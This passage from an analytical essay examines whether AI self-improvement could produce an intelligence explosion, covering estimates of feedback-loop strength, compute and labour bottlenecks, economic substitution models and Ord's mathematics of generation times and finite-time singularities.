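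Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts instead that adding agents and computing power to a problem brings more and more waste and repetition. It borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought each advance in understanding intelligence would make the next one harder. One reason to expect repetition, given in Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), is that AI agents are usually copies of one model with the same training. A thousand of them may bring far fewer than a thousand different ideas.

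### Naam's estimate of the feedback loop

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback loop in AI self-improvement would have to become roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He doubts that it could run away without a major conceptual breakthrough. He still expects very rapid progress, with superhuman ability in areas such as formal mathematics where a computer can check the answer, and he thinks that AI will eventually improve itself without human help.

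A loop sustains itself when each gain leads to another of equal size. If we call that strength 1, Naam's estimate puts the present loop at between 0.1 and 0.2. AI would then be helping to improve AI, but the further gains from each improvement would soon die away. A 10 per cent improvement would lead to a further 1 to 2 per cent, then to much smaller gains, for a total of between 11 and 12.5 per cent.

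The estimate is so low because Naam finds diminishing returns at every step of the loop, and the reductions multiply. For example, if a loop has three steps and each halves a small percentage gain, only an eighth of the original gain comes back, which is within Naam's range.

In an October 2026 follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam highlights one especially weak step. OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text a language model processes) per researcher, but experiments per researcher grew only by a factor of 1.6. If a power law connects the two, its exponent is about 0.1, and doubling the number of experiments would take about 1,200 times as many tokens.

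Naam also finds steep diminishing returns to the computing power that developers use to train models and to let them think for longer, so progress can continue at the same pace only if resources keep growing. In work summarised by Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly find that AI progress has sped up, but that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As with Moore's law, that makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

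### OpenAI's research tasks

Naam's other main evidence is a report in which OpenAI grouped its internal research tasks by how long a person would need for them and recorded how often its models succeeded with and without human help. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time. They reached 80 per cent on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. The 80 per cent figure covers January to July 2026, and the results for July alone were similar.

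Fully automated research would mean completing long chains of such tasks. If failures were independent and the AI could not correct them, a system that succeeds at 86 per cent of tasks would complete ten in a row about 22 per cent of the time. It would complete 32 in a row, or eight hours of quarter-hour tasks, less than 1 per cent of the time. This calculation is pessimistic because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but it shows why Naam thinks full automation is a long way off.

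Naam contrasts OpenAI's result with much longer estimates from elsewhere. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a coding task an AI can complete at a given success rate. For models without a METR result, Naam uses Epoch AI's rule of thumb that every five-point gain on its index of AI capability roughly doubles the METR figure.

| Source of the estimate | Task length at 80 per cent success | Multiple of OpenAI's figure |
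|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research tasks | About 15 minutes | 1 |
| METR's test of Claude Mythos Preview | 3 hours | 12 |
| Extrapolation for GPT-5.6 Sol | About 4 hours | 16 |
| Extrapolation for GPT-6 Astra | About 11 hours | 44 |
| *AI 2027* forecast for July 2026 | About 11 hours | 44 |

Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder for AI than benchmarks and forecasts suggest. He acknowledges that the figures are not directly comparable. METR's tasks differ from the work of OpenAI's researchers, and two of the longer figures are extrapolations. Researchers may also step in to save time on a task the AI would have finished anyway, which would lower its score for working unaided. These differences could explain some of the gap but are unlikely to explain all of it.

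A separate experiment on open-ended research supports his reading. According to Salvaggio, AI agents tried to answer the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they used feedback badly and persisted with approaches that had plainly failed. Naam also notes that Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that AI collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of its research and development tasks but completed none autonomously.

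### Objections to Naam's axes and curve fits

Naam's evidence on the strength of the loop comes from research that people still direct. A company that multiplies its tokens 124-fold may run few extra experiments because its staff have no time to plan them, or because it has no spare chips to run them on. Automation could remove the limit on staff time but not the limit on chips. Naam replies, correctly, that full automation would not eliminate diminishing returns. But the returns could be better than they are now, so present data may understate the strength of an automated loop.

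His choice of axes also matters. Tokens measure how much text the models process. They are a poor measure of research labour because a model can use many tokens checking its work or making a failed attempt. The number of experiments doesn't show whether they have become more informative. If better AI helps researchers choose one good experiment instead of three poor ones, the count falls even though research has improved.

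Test scores create a similar problem. Naam observes that many scores rise roughly logarithmically with the computing power spent on an answer. But a score cannot exceed 100 per cent, so its curve must eventually flatten. An AI whose score rises from 90 to 99 per cent gains only 9 points but makes a tenth as many mistakes. By the same calculation as before, its chance of completing ten tasks in a row rises from 35 to 90 per cent.

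In Naam's argument, the shape of the fitted curve matters most for large groups of agents working in parallel. Eth and Davidson assume proportional returns in their toy case. Naam reports that a 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others assumes even higher returns, with software progress becoming about 2.6 times as fast when research labour doubles. Davidson and Houlden's central value of λ implies a factor of only about 1.5. In the experiments Naam reviews, adding agents helped solve many problems faster but did much less to make harder problems solvable. He judges the returns on harder problems to be logarithmic or worse.

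With logarithmic returns, self-improvement would eventually slow, though it could accelerate first. Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency doubles the research force, which raises research output by a fixed amount. Suppose also that each new doubling takes 10 per cent more research than the last. If output starts near zero, it grows by more than 10 per cent at each of the first few doublings, so progress accelerates. After about the tenth doubling, when software is about a thousand times as efficient as at the start, output grows by less than 10 per cent each time and progress slows.

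It is hard to tell from present data whether returns are logarithmic. Naam compares the results with theoretical models at 100 agents, then extrapolates to a billion, ten million times as many. A power law with an exponent of 0.1 and a logarithmic curve with the same gain from the first doubling of agents differ by about 7 per cent at 100 agents, which noisy experiments could easily miss. At a billion agents, they differ by a factor of 2.5. Both curves are far below the proportional returns in Eth and Davidson's example, so Naam's doubts about proportional returns do not depend on which curve is right, although his figures for a billion agents do.

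He acknowledges much of this. He calls his calibration tentative, says the experiments are imperfect, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. About 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran together for 88 hours succeeded on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. He does not think this settles the matter, because the result does not show how much the additional agents contributed.

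Naam's September essay also predates METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes the report's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. This finding weakens Naam's argument that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. It does not refute his estimate of the feedback loop, because the doubled pace could be a one-off speed-up and AI may not be its only cause.

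## The case that the slowest steps would set the pace

METR found the doubled pace at Anthropic on well-specified tasks, and much of AI research is hard to specify. People also choose questions, wait for experiments to finish and interpret ambiguous results. On the third view of self-improvement, these slower steps would come to set the pace, because speeding up one part of a process doesn't shorten the rest.

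Suppose a research project takes 100 days. If AI makes 90 days of the work instant, the project takes the remaining 10 days, so research is ten times as fast. If AI makes only 50 days of the work instant, research is twice as fast, and no further improvement at those tasks will help. The table adds a less extreme case, in which AI does its share of the work ten times as fast as people do.

| Share of the work that AI takes over | Overall speed-up if AI is ten times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI is instant |
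|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Programming at Anthropic is an example of partial speed-up. The company reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* in July 2026 that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure, since a researcher who used to spend half the day coding and now codes eight times as fast would get 1.8 times as much done.

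### Replacing computing power with labour

The arithmetic assumes that more of one kind of work can never make up for a shortage of another. Real laboratories have some room to adapt. For instance, a laboratory with more researchers but no extra chips could plan each experiment more carefully and run fewer. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use about σ per cent more computing power per researcher. The two inputs are good substitutes if σ is above 1 and poor ones if it is below 1.

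A standard formula combines labour, L, and computing power, C, into research effort, R:

R = [γ C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on computing power. Suppose that γ is 0.5, that both inputs start at 1, and that AI then multiplies labour by 100 while the number of chips stays the same. If σ is 2, the inner exponents are 1/2 and research effort, R, rises from 1 to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. If σ is 0.5, the inner exponents are −1 and R rises from 1 to only 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 1.98.

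| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whenever σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips limits how far research effort can grow. At 0.5 the limit takes effect almost at once, but at 0.9 it is so high that a laboratory might not notice it for years.

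Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when software alone could drive an explosion if AI can do all the research labour but the number of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, the condition is the same as in Jones's equation, where λ, which allows for duplicated effort, must exceed β, which represents ideas getting harder to find. If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's weight must exceed β. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate uses this second condition and only just meets it.

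If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. A fixed team of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If ideas instead get harder to find, software would keep improving, but at a falling percentage rate.

### Weak links in the economy

The same formula can combine many tasks instead of two inputs. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied AI with a model of this kind, in which machines take over a growing share of the tasks that produce goods and ideas. According to the summary in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), bottlenecks may hold growth back, but growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

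Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold up the rest "weak links". His best-known example, which *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes, is the space shuttle Challenger, lost in 1986 after a rubber seal failed. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones also points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

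Jones and Tonetti calculate how much the economy would gain if machines became infinitely productive at some of its tasks. Those tasks would no longer constrain the others, so their term drops out of the formula and output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of national income that those tasks account for. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. With σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would therefore raise output by only about 2 per cent. Suppose instead that AI did all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. Output would rise by 19 per cent with σ at 0.3, by half with σ at 0.5, and to 3.4 times its old level with σ at 0.75.

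They prefer a value of 0.3, the average in one survey of research on how easily machines replace workers. Most such studies find values below 1, and spending on computers also suggests this. Computing's share of American business income fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent recently, even as computing became cheaper. If it were a good substitute for other inputs, businesses would have devoted more of their spending to it.

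These values describe a whole economy, including work such as teaching kindergarten and rewiring old buildings. They may be a poor guide to an AI laboratory, where nearly all the work happens on computers.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep outpacing people at the rate seen across American business since 1950, annual growth rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, annual growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The figures are preliminary and depend on estimates of past automation that Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT.

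*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) replies that poor substitution between tasks mostly postpones the gains, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. In the 100-day project, if AI takes over one more day of the work each year and does it instantly, research becomes about 1 per cent faster in the first year. Its speed doubles between the 98th year and the 99th, when the remaining human work falls from two days to one. Growth therefore depends heavily on how soon automation comes. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts economic growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest of Jones's scenarios that it discusses, because it expects automation to come sooner.

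The model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) produces an explosion in finite time even when tasks are strongly complementary and extra data brings steeply diminishing returns. In that model, data makes automated tasks more productive, extends automation to new tasks and never wears out. Sceptics could accept the mathematics and still doubt that data will keep extending automation to the hardest tasks.

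### Automating AI research task by task

Benjamin Jones has applied the argument to research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises his work as showing that steps that are hard to improve limit how much AI can add to the production of ideas. Tadepalli (2026) builds a model of this kind for AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and fits it to data.

Tadepalli objects that the standard equation treats enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one. That would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Runaway growth requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency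 improves, the tasks that still need people hold back the rest. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour does not grow.

To estimate how fast capability is improving, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling would let AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needed people. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth in the time horizon to better software and takes σ = 0.61 from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation. *GATE* uses a single constant to model how human and AI labour combine, an approach it describes as "quite simplified".

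The calculation gives a return to research for each condition, with a threshold of 1. The return is 3.45 for capability. For efficiency it is only 1.07, because efficiency has been rising about 2.5-fold a year while staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold. Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
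| Both conditions hold, so growth runs away | 49% |
| Efficiency improves too slowly | 37% |
| Capability improves too slowly | 7% |
| Both improve too slowly | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and describe past AI development. Still, the estimate counts against the simplest weak-link argument. If AI keeps taking over tasks at this rate, the shrinking human share is not the main obstacle. Even if σ were 0, the capability score would be about 1.35 with the other parameters at their central values.

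However, that conclusion depends on METR's tests representing AI research. OpenAI's results on its own research tasks were much weaker and had barely improved by July, so the time horizon for real research may be growing more slowly. The model also assumes that AI will eventually reach every task, however long that takes, and leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments.

### Evidence on computing power for experiments

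Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for labour and computing power from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, of staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and the computing power used in training. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, so if the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using far more computing power per researcher. If the relative price of labour doubled, computing power per researcher would rise about sixfold with σ at 2.58 and would not change with σ at 0.

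One version of the formula uses raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58, which makes labour a good substitute for computing power. The other assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models, so it divides the computing power available for research by the amount needed to train a leading model. This gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

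The two versions give different answers because they imply opposite changes in price. A unit of computing power became cheaper, and companies spent a larger share of their budgets on it, as they would with a good substitute. But leading models grew so quickly that the price of a nearly full-size experiment rose faster than wages. If companies spend a growing share of their budgets on something as its relative price rises, they probably cannot easily do without it.

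| Data or method | σ if raw computing power matters | σ if large experiments matter |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as similar to their main results, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. The difference may be small in practice, because a value so close to 1 allows a lot of substitution before the ceiling matters.

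A more serious weakness is that they had no direct data on computing power for research. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Because the second version adjusts for training, this assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, so the ratio between computing power and staff can vary only with the number of staff. The estimate near zero therefore shows that staff numbers barely followed relative prices, which is weak evidence about experiments.

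Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing for experiments in 2024, and only 10 per cent for final training runs. A wrong ratio would not matter if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Smaller experiments, better choices and more chips

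Researchers can work around a shortage of chips by experimenting on small models and extrapolating. If a test at a thousandth of full size is equally informative, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu allow for this, but they find that a fixed advantage raises research effort only once and does not change the condition for an explosion. To remove the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

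Forethought's argument that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs has a similar limit. It works if researchers can keep running experiments that match older models, but the gain disappears if they need to test on models as large as the newest ones. With a fixed number of chips, a laboratory can do only so many full-size training runs a year, however good its software becomes.

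Small experiments could miss some of the most valuable improvements in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues report a finding by Hans Gundlach and others that better algorithms improved the efficiency of initial training by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models simply because companies kept building larger models. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for different methods.

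Choosing experiments better is another way to replace computing power with thought. If only one experiment in ten now leads to an improvement, choosing perfectly would make the same chips ten times as productive. That gain could not be repeated unless successful experiments also became more informative. It is also hard to predict how good AI could become at choosing, because an experiment's value lies partly in results that nobody expected.

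The most direct solution is to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year and the world's AI computing capacity about 3.3-fold. If labour is abundant but a poor substitute for chips, research effort would grow roughly as fast as their supply. Under Jones's equation, software would then improve at a steady exponential rate, which would be rapid but not a runaway driven by software alone.

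Revenue may not pay for this spending indefinitely. Investors still supply much of the money, and spending cannot keep tripling once it takes up a large part of the economy. Local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

### Delays and ceilings

A bottleneck delays rapid growth if AI or investment can keep relieving it, but caps the speed-up if it is essential, hard to replace and fixed.

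| Bottleneck | Delays growth if | Limits the speed-up permanently if |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks that need people | AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks | Some essential tasks always need people |
| Computing power for experiments | The supply of chips keeps growing, or each experiment needs fewer | The supply stops growing and labour is a poor substitute |
| Data | AI can keep producing or collecting useful data | Progress needs data that AI cannot obtain |
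| Software components near their limits | Developers can replace the component with a different method | The component is essential and has no better replacement |

In Jones and Tonetti's model, long-run growth depends on whether AI takes over the last few tasks. If 5 per cent of tasks always need people, infinite productivity at all the others raises output about 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3. Growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year. If AI eventually takes over every task, growth explodes. In their simulation based on ordinary business, the two futures look almost the same for 75 years, so people could not tell from a long period of accelerating growth which one was coming.

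Improvements to training data could bring either one-time or repeated gains. Better filtering of the text used in initial training may bring a large gain only once, while AI could keep helping to create new exercises for later training.

Software components have the clearest limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency, so it can only become twice as efficient. They also consider two necessary processes that each use half of the total computing power. If AI makes one of them need almost none, overall efficiency only doubles, and the growth spurt ends unless AI also improves the other. The minimum length of a development cycle can similarly limit the pace of progress.

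*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) treats power supply and the speed at which data moves between chips as caps on how fast an AI system can improve, and shows when such caps alone rule out infinite capability at a finite date. Capability could still keep rising under such a cap. If it could rise by at most 10 units a year, it could gain 1,000 units in a century without ever reaching infinity at a finite date. A company could also raise the cap by building another power station.

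## What curve the feedback would trace

Under the equation dA/dt = kA^p, growth is exponential when p is 1 and reaches infinity at a finite date when p is even slightly higher, with nothing in between. The models built on Jones's equation have the same gap. Ord argues in an August 2026 paper that the gap comes from the equation's form and is not a fact about AI. Growth can outpace every exponential without ever reaching infinity, and he finds that this is the usual result once a model includes the time each round of improvement takes.

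Some economists avoid the problem by accepting only an exponent of p = 1. They argue that a higher exponent predicts infinite knowledge in the future, and a lower one implies that knowledge began at zero on a particular date in the past. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) answers that a simplified model need not hold for all time.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

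Ord replaces kA^p with a general function f(A), which gives the speed of progress at each level of capability. At that speed, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the times for every gain from the starting level A₀ upwards gives

time to infinity = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Capability reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when this total is finite, as long as f(A) stays above zero. This is known as Osgood's test, and Jafari and colleagues use it too. If capability starts at 1 and f(A) = 0.1A², the total is 10 years. If f(A) = 0.1A instead, every doubling takes about seven years, so the total is infinite.

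Now let f(A) be A log A, using natural logarithms. The percentage growth rate is then log A, which rises as A does, so growth is super-exponential. Starting from 2, the first doubling takes 0.69 years, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. But the doublings do not shorten fast enough for A to become infinite in a finite time. Ten of them take 2.4 years, a million take 13.8, and the total time grows without limit. The solution is A = A₀^(e^t), which is called doubly exponential because the exponent grows exponentially.

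The table compares this curve with an exponential and a curve whose growth exponent is 2. All three start at a capability of 2 and initially grow at a rate that would double it in a year.

| Year | dA/dt = A log A | dA/dt = kA² | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 4 |
| 1.4 | 17 | 68 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 168 | None: A becomes infinite at year 1.44 | 8 |
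| 3 | 1.1 million | None | 16 |

After working this out, Ord learned that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had favoured A log A in a 2003 exchange with the roboticist Hans Moravec and the writer Vernor Vinge. People associate Kurzweil with the technological singularity, but he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge, and he thought the long-run record of technology already showed doubly exponential growth. Ord and Kurzweil both justify the equation by supposing that A is the number of AI researchers and that each contributes in proportion to log A, because other researchers' results help a little. Total progress is then proportional to A log A.

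The middle ground between exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite in finite time is narrow. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) wrote exponents just above 1 as (n+1)/n and found that capability follows (n/(n−t))^n, which becomes infinite when t reaches n. Davidson and Houlden's central exponent of 1.05 corresponds to n = 20. At t = 1, when an exponential with the same start has grown 2.7-fold, capability is less than 3 per cent above that exponential. At t = 10 it is 48 times as high, and at t = 20 it is infinite. Moravec also found that squaring the logarithmic factor in his version of A log A makes capability infinite in finite time again.

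A slight drag from ideas getting harder to find has the opposite effect. If f(A) is A^0.95 log A, the growth rate rises until A reaches nearly 500 million, then falls towards zero. Such a curve would look like a runaway over any range people are likely to care about, although its growth is slower than exponential in the long run.

### Improvement in rounds

In a differential equation, every tiny gain helps with the next one immediately. In practice, developers have to train a new model, test it and put it to work before it can help build its successor. Ord compares this to the howl when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. The sound rises in steps because each increase must travel through the air back to the microphone. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second. In AI research the steps may last months. Ord calls the length of a step the generation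 time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

Suppose capability A rises by f(A) at the end of each round. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, it grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. In the continuous version of this rule, A becomes infinite in the time of a single round. If growth happens in rounds and each takes at least some minimum time, however short, A always stays finite, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

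Infinity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord's theorem gives the exact condition. If T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on are the generation times, capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite number, and
- the gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

He calls the requirement on generation times the Zeno condition. Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet it because they add up to 1, but generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit. The gains can shrink from round to round, as long as their total is unlimited. Exceeding one requirement cannot make up for failing the other.

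Ord illustrates the theorem with two extreme cases. In the first, the nth round takes a time of 1/n and multiplies the current capability, A, by 2^A, but capability never reaches infinity. In the second, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds only 1/n to capability, which reaches infinity at a time of about 100. If both start at 1, after four rounds the first has a capability 620 digits long, while the second has reached about 3. The theorem correctly identifies which curve reaches infinity, but the other curve grows far faster over the first four rounds.

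The theorem also shows why a shrinking doubling time doesn't mean that growth will reach infinity in finite time. In the A² example, the generation time stays constant, but successive generations bring 1, 1.6, 2.8, 5.4 and 10.8 doublings, so the doubling time falls towards zero.

### Solomonoff's model with a minimum generation time

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, built a model in the 1980s in which progress explodes because each generation takes less time than the last. In Ord's simplified version, computing speed doubles every two years until AI takes over the research behind it. The AIs run on the computers they improve, so each doubling makes them twice as fast and halves the time to the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point computing speed in the model becomes infinite.

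Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to adopt a new design.

| Doublings completed | Computing speed | Year reached with no minimum | Year reached with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| 20 | About 1 million | Two minutes before the end of year 4 | 7.75 |

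The two histories are identical until late in the fourth year. After that, the minimum limits growth to four doublings a year, so speed increases sixteenfold every year. This growth is still exponential, but far faster than the doubling every two years at the start of the example.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used slower figures and included spending. In his model, computing costs halve every four years while only people do the research, and every two years once AI doubles the size of the research community. The community's growth rate then depends on yearly spending and on how much computing power a dollar buys. If a year's spending at starting prices buys computing power equal to a tenth of the human community's capacity, his equations reach infinity in about 11 years. With ten times that spending they take under 5 years, and with a tenth of it about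 21.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations would have stopped being valid, but he thought the research community would very likely grow a hundredfold within those 11 years. In his equations, the community grows about tenfold in the first ten years and reaches a hundredfold only about six weeks before the infinity. By then, computing costs would have to halve every two weeks. Davidson and colleagues expect new chip technology to take many months to reach the factories, so a minimum generation time would interrupt the explosion well before the community reached the hundredfold growth that Solomonoff considered a cautious forecast.

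### From human pace to machine pace

Ord thinks it very unlikely that AI research could bring its generation time close to zero. The loops that contribute to self-improvement differ in length. Replacing the light-based machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, improving the method of initial training takes months, and an AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds. He expects the very short loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else about the AI changes, because they cover only a tiny part of what makes an AI good at research.

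He therefore considers it plausible that growth would go through several phases. At first, people would do the research and capability would grow exponentially at a human pace. As AI took over the research, generation times would fall and growth would become super-exponential. Once generation times could not fall further, growth would be exponential again, but at a machine pace. Finally, it would slow and level off, making the whole path an S-curve.

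The machine-paced exponential depends on each round multiplying capability by the same factor. If each round added a fixed amount instead, a minimum generation time would make growth linear. If the factor rose with each round, growth would stay super-exponential. Ord finds a constant factor quite plausible but doesn't derive it from data, and the estimates of returns to research in earlier sections are too uncertain to show whether the factor is constant.

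He also does not assume that the plateau lies near perfect intelligence. Growth might stop at the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do. It might also stop because the training data leave out knowledge that nobody has written down, or because the AI that started the process had flaws its successors could not escape. So different explosions could end at different levels. In the very long run, even space travel would not allow endless exponential growth in resources because, as Sandberg notes, the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows only as the cube of time.

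### Whether the minimum matters when the plateau is high

A minimum generation time can matter even if capability would reach a plateau far above human level anyway. How much it matters depends on how long the minimum is and how much growth is still to come. The table repeats the two-year example with different minimums.

| Shortest possible round | Years to grow eightfold | Years to grow a thousandfold | Years to grow a millionfold |
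|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| One month | 3.5 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Three months | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| Six months | 3.5 | 7 | 12 |
| One year | 4 | 11 | 21 |
| Two years, so no speed-up | 6 | 20 | 40 |

If the plateau is only eight times the starting level, a minimum of six months or less makes no difference, because growth stops before the minimum takes effect. If the plateau is a million times the starting level, a three-month minimum roughly doubles the time needed to reach it. The minimum doesn't lower the plateau, and the rise still takes less than a fifth of the time it would take at the human pace.

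The minimum matters more for how much time people would have to react. Without one, the rise from a thousandfold to a millionfold takes about a day and a half. With a three-month minimum, it takes two and a half years, long enough for a government to pass a law or a rival to copy some of the methods. Ord still regards fast exponential growth as dangerous in itself.

All of this assumes that each round doubles capability. In the A² example, five three-month rounds take capability from 1 to more than 3 million in 15 months, even though the generation time never shrinks. A minimum generation time prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it limits how fast capability grows only if the gain per round is limited too. Ord's result is therefore a much weaker argument against the runaway view than it first appears. Davidson and Houlden, for example, forecast a few years' progress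 within one year, and the theorem doesn't make that less likely.

### How the choice of measure affects the verdict

The same history of progress can follow different curves on different scales, such as the logarithmic ratings used in chess. Ord points out that the choice of scale affects the test for super-exponential growth but usually not the test for infinity.

| Growth in playing strength | Growth in the rating |
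|---|---|
| Exponential | Linear |
| Doubly exponential | Exponential |
| Infinite at year 10 | Infinite at year 10, but rising more slowly on the way |

For example, if strength rises as 1/(1 − t/10), it is 10 times its starting level at year 9, 100 times at year 9.9 and 1,000 times at year 9.99. The rating gains 400 points with each tenfold increase. Both measures reach infinity at year 10 because a logarithm grows without limit whenever the original number does. By contrast, growth that is doubly exponential in strength would be only exponential in ratings, and both scales are valid.

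Perceived progress can follow a different curve from actual progress. In Sandberg's simple model, based on an idea of Yudkowsky's, machine intelligence rises in a straight line, but people notice differences near their own level far more than differences below it. Progress therefore seems nearly flat until machines approach the human level, when it suddenly seems to shoot upwards.

Progress can become infinite on one measure while staying finite on another. Suppose an AI fails at 10 per cent of its tasks and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a year. The average number of tasks per failure, a version of what engineers call the mean time between failures, is 10 at the start, 20 at year 5, 100 at year 9 and infinite at year 10. This is a hyperbola with a growth exponent of 2. Over the same ten years, the AI's success rate rises in a straight line from 90 to 100 per cent. Ord borrows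 a distinction from physics, where an infinity can come from the coordinates rather than the thing they describe. Physicists took decades to recognise that the infinity at a black hole's event horizon was of this kind.

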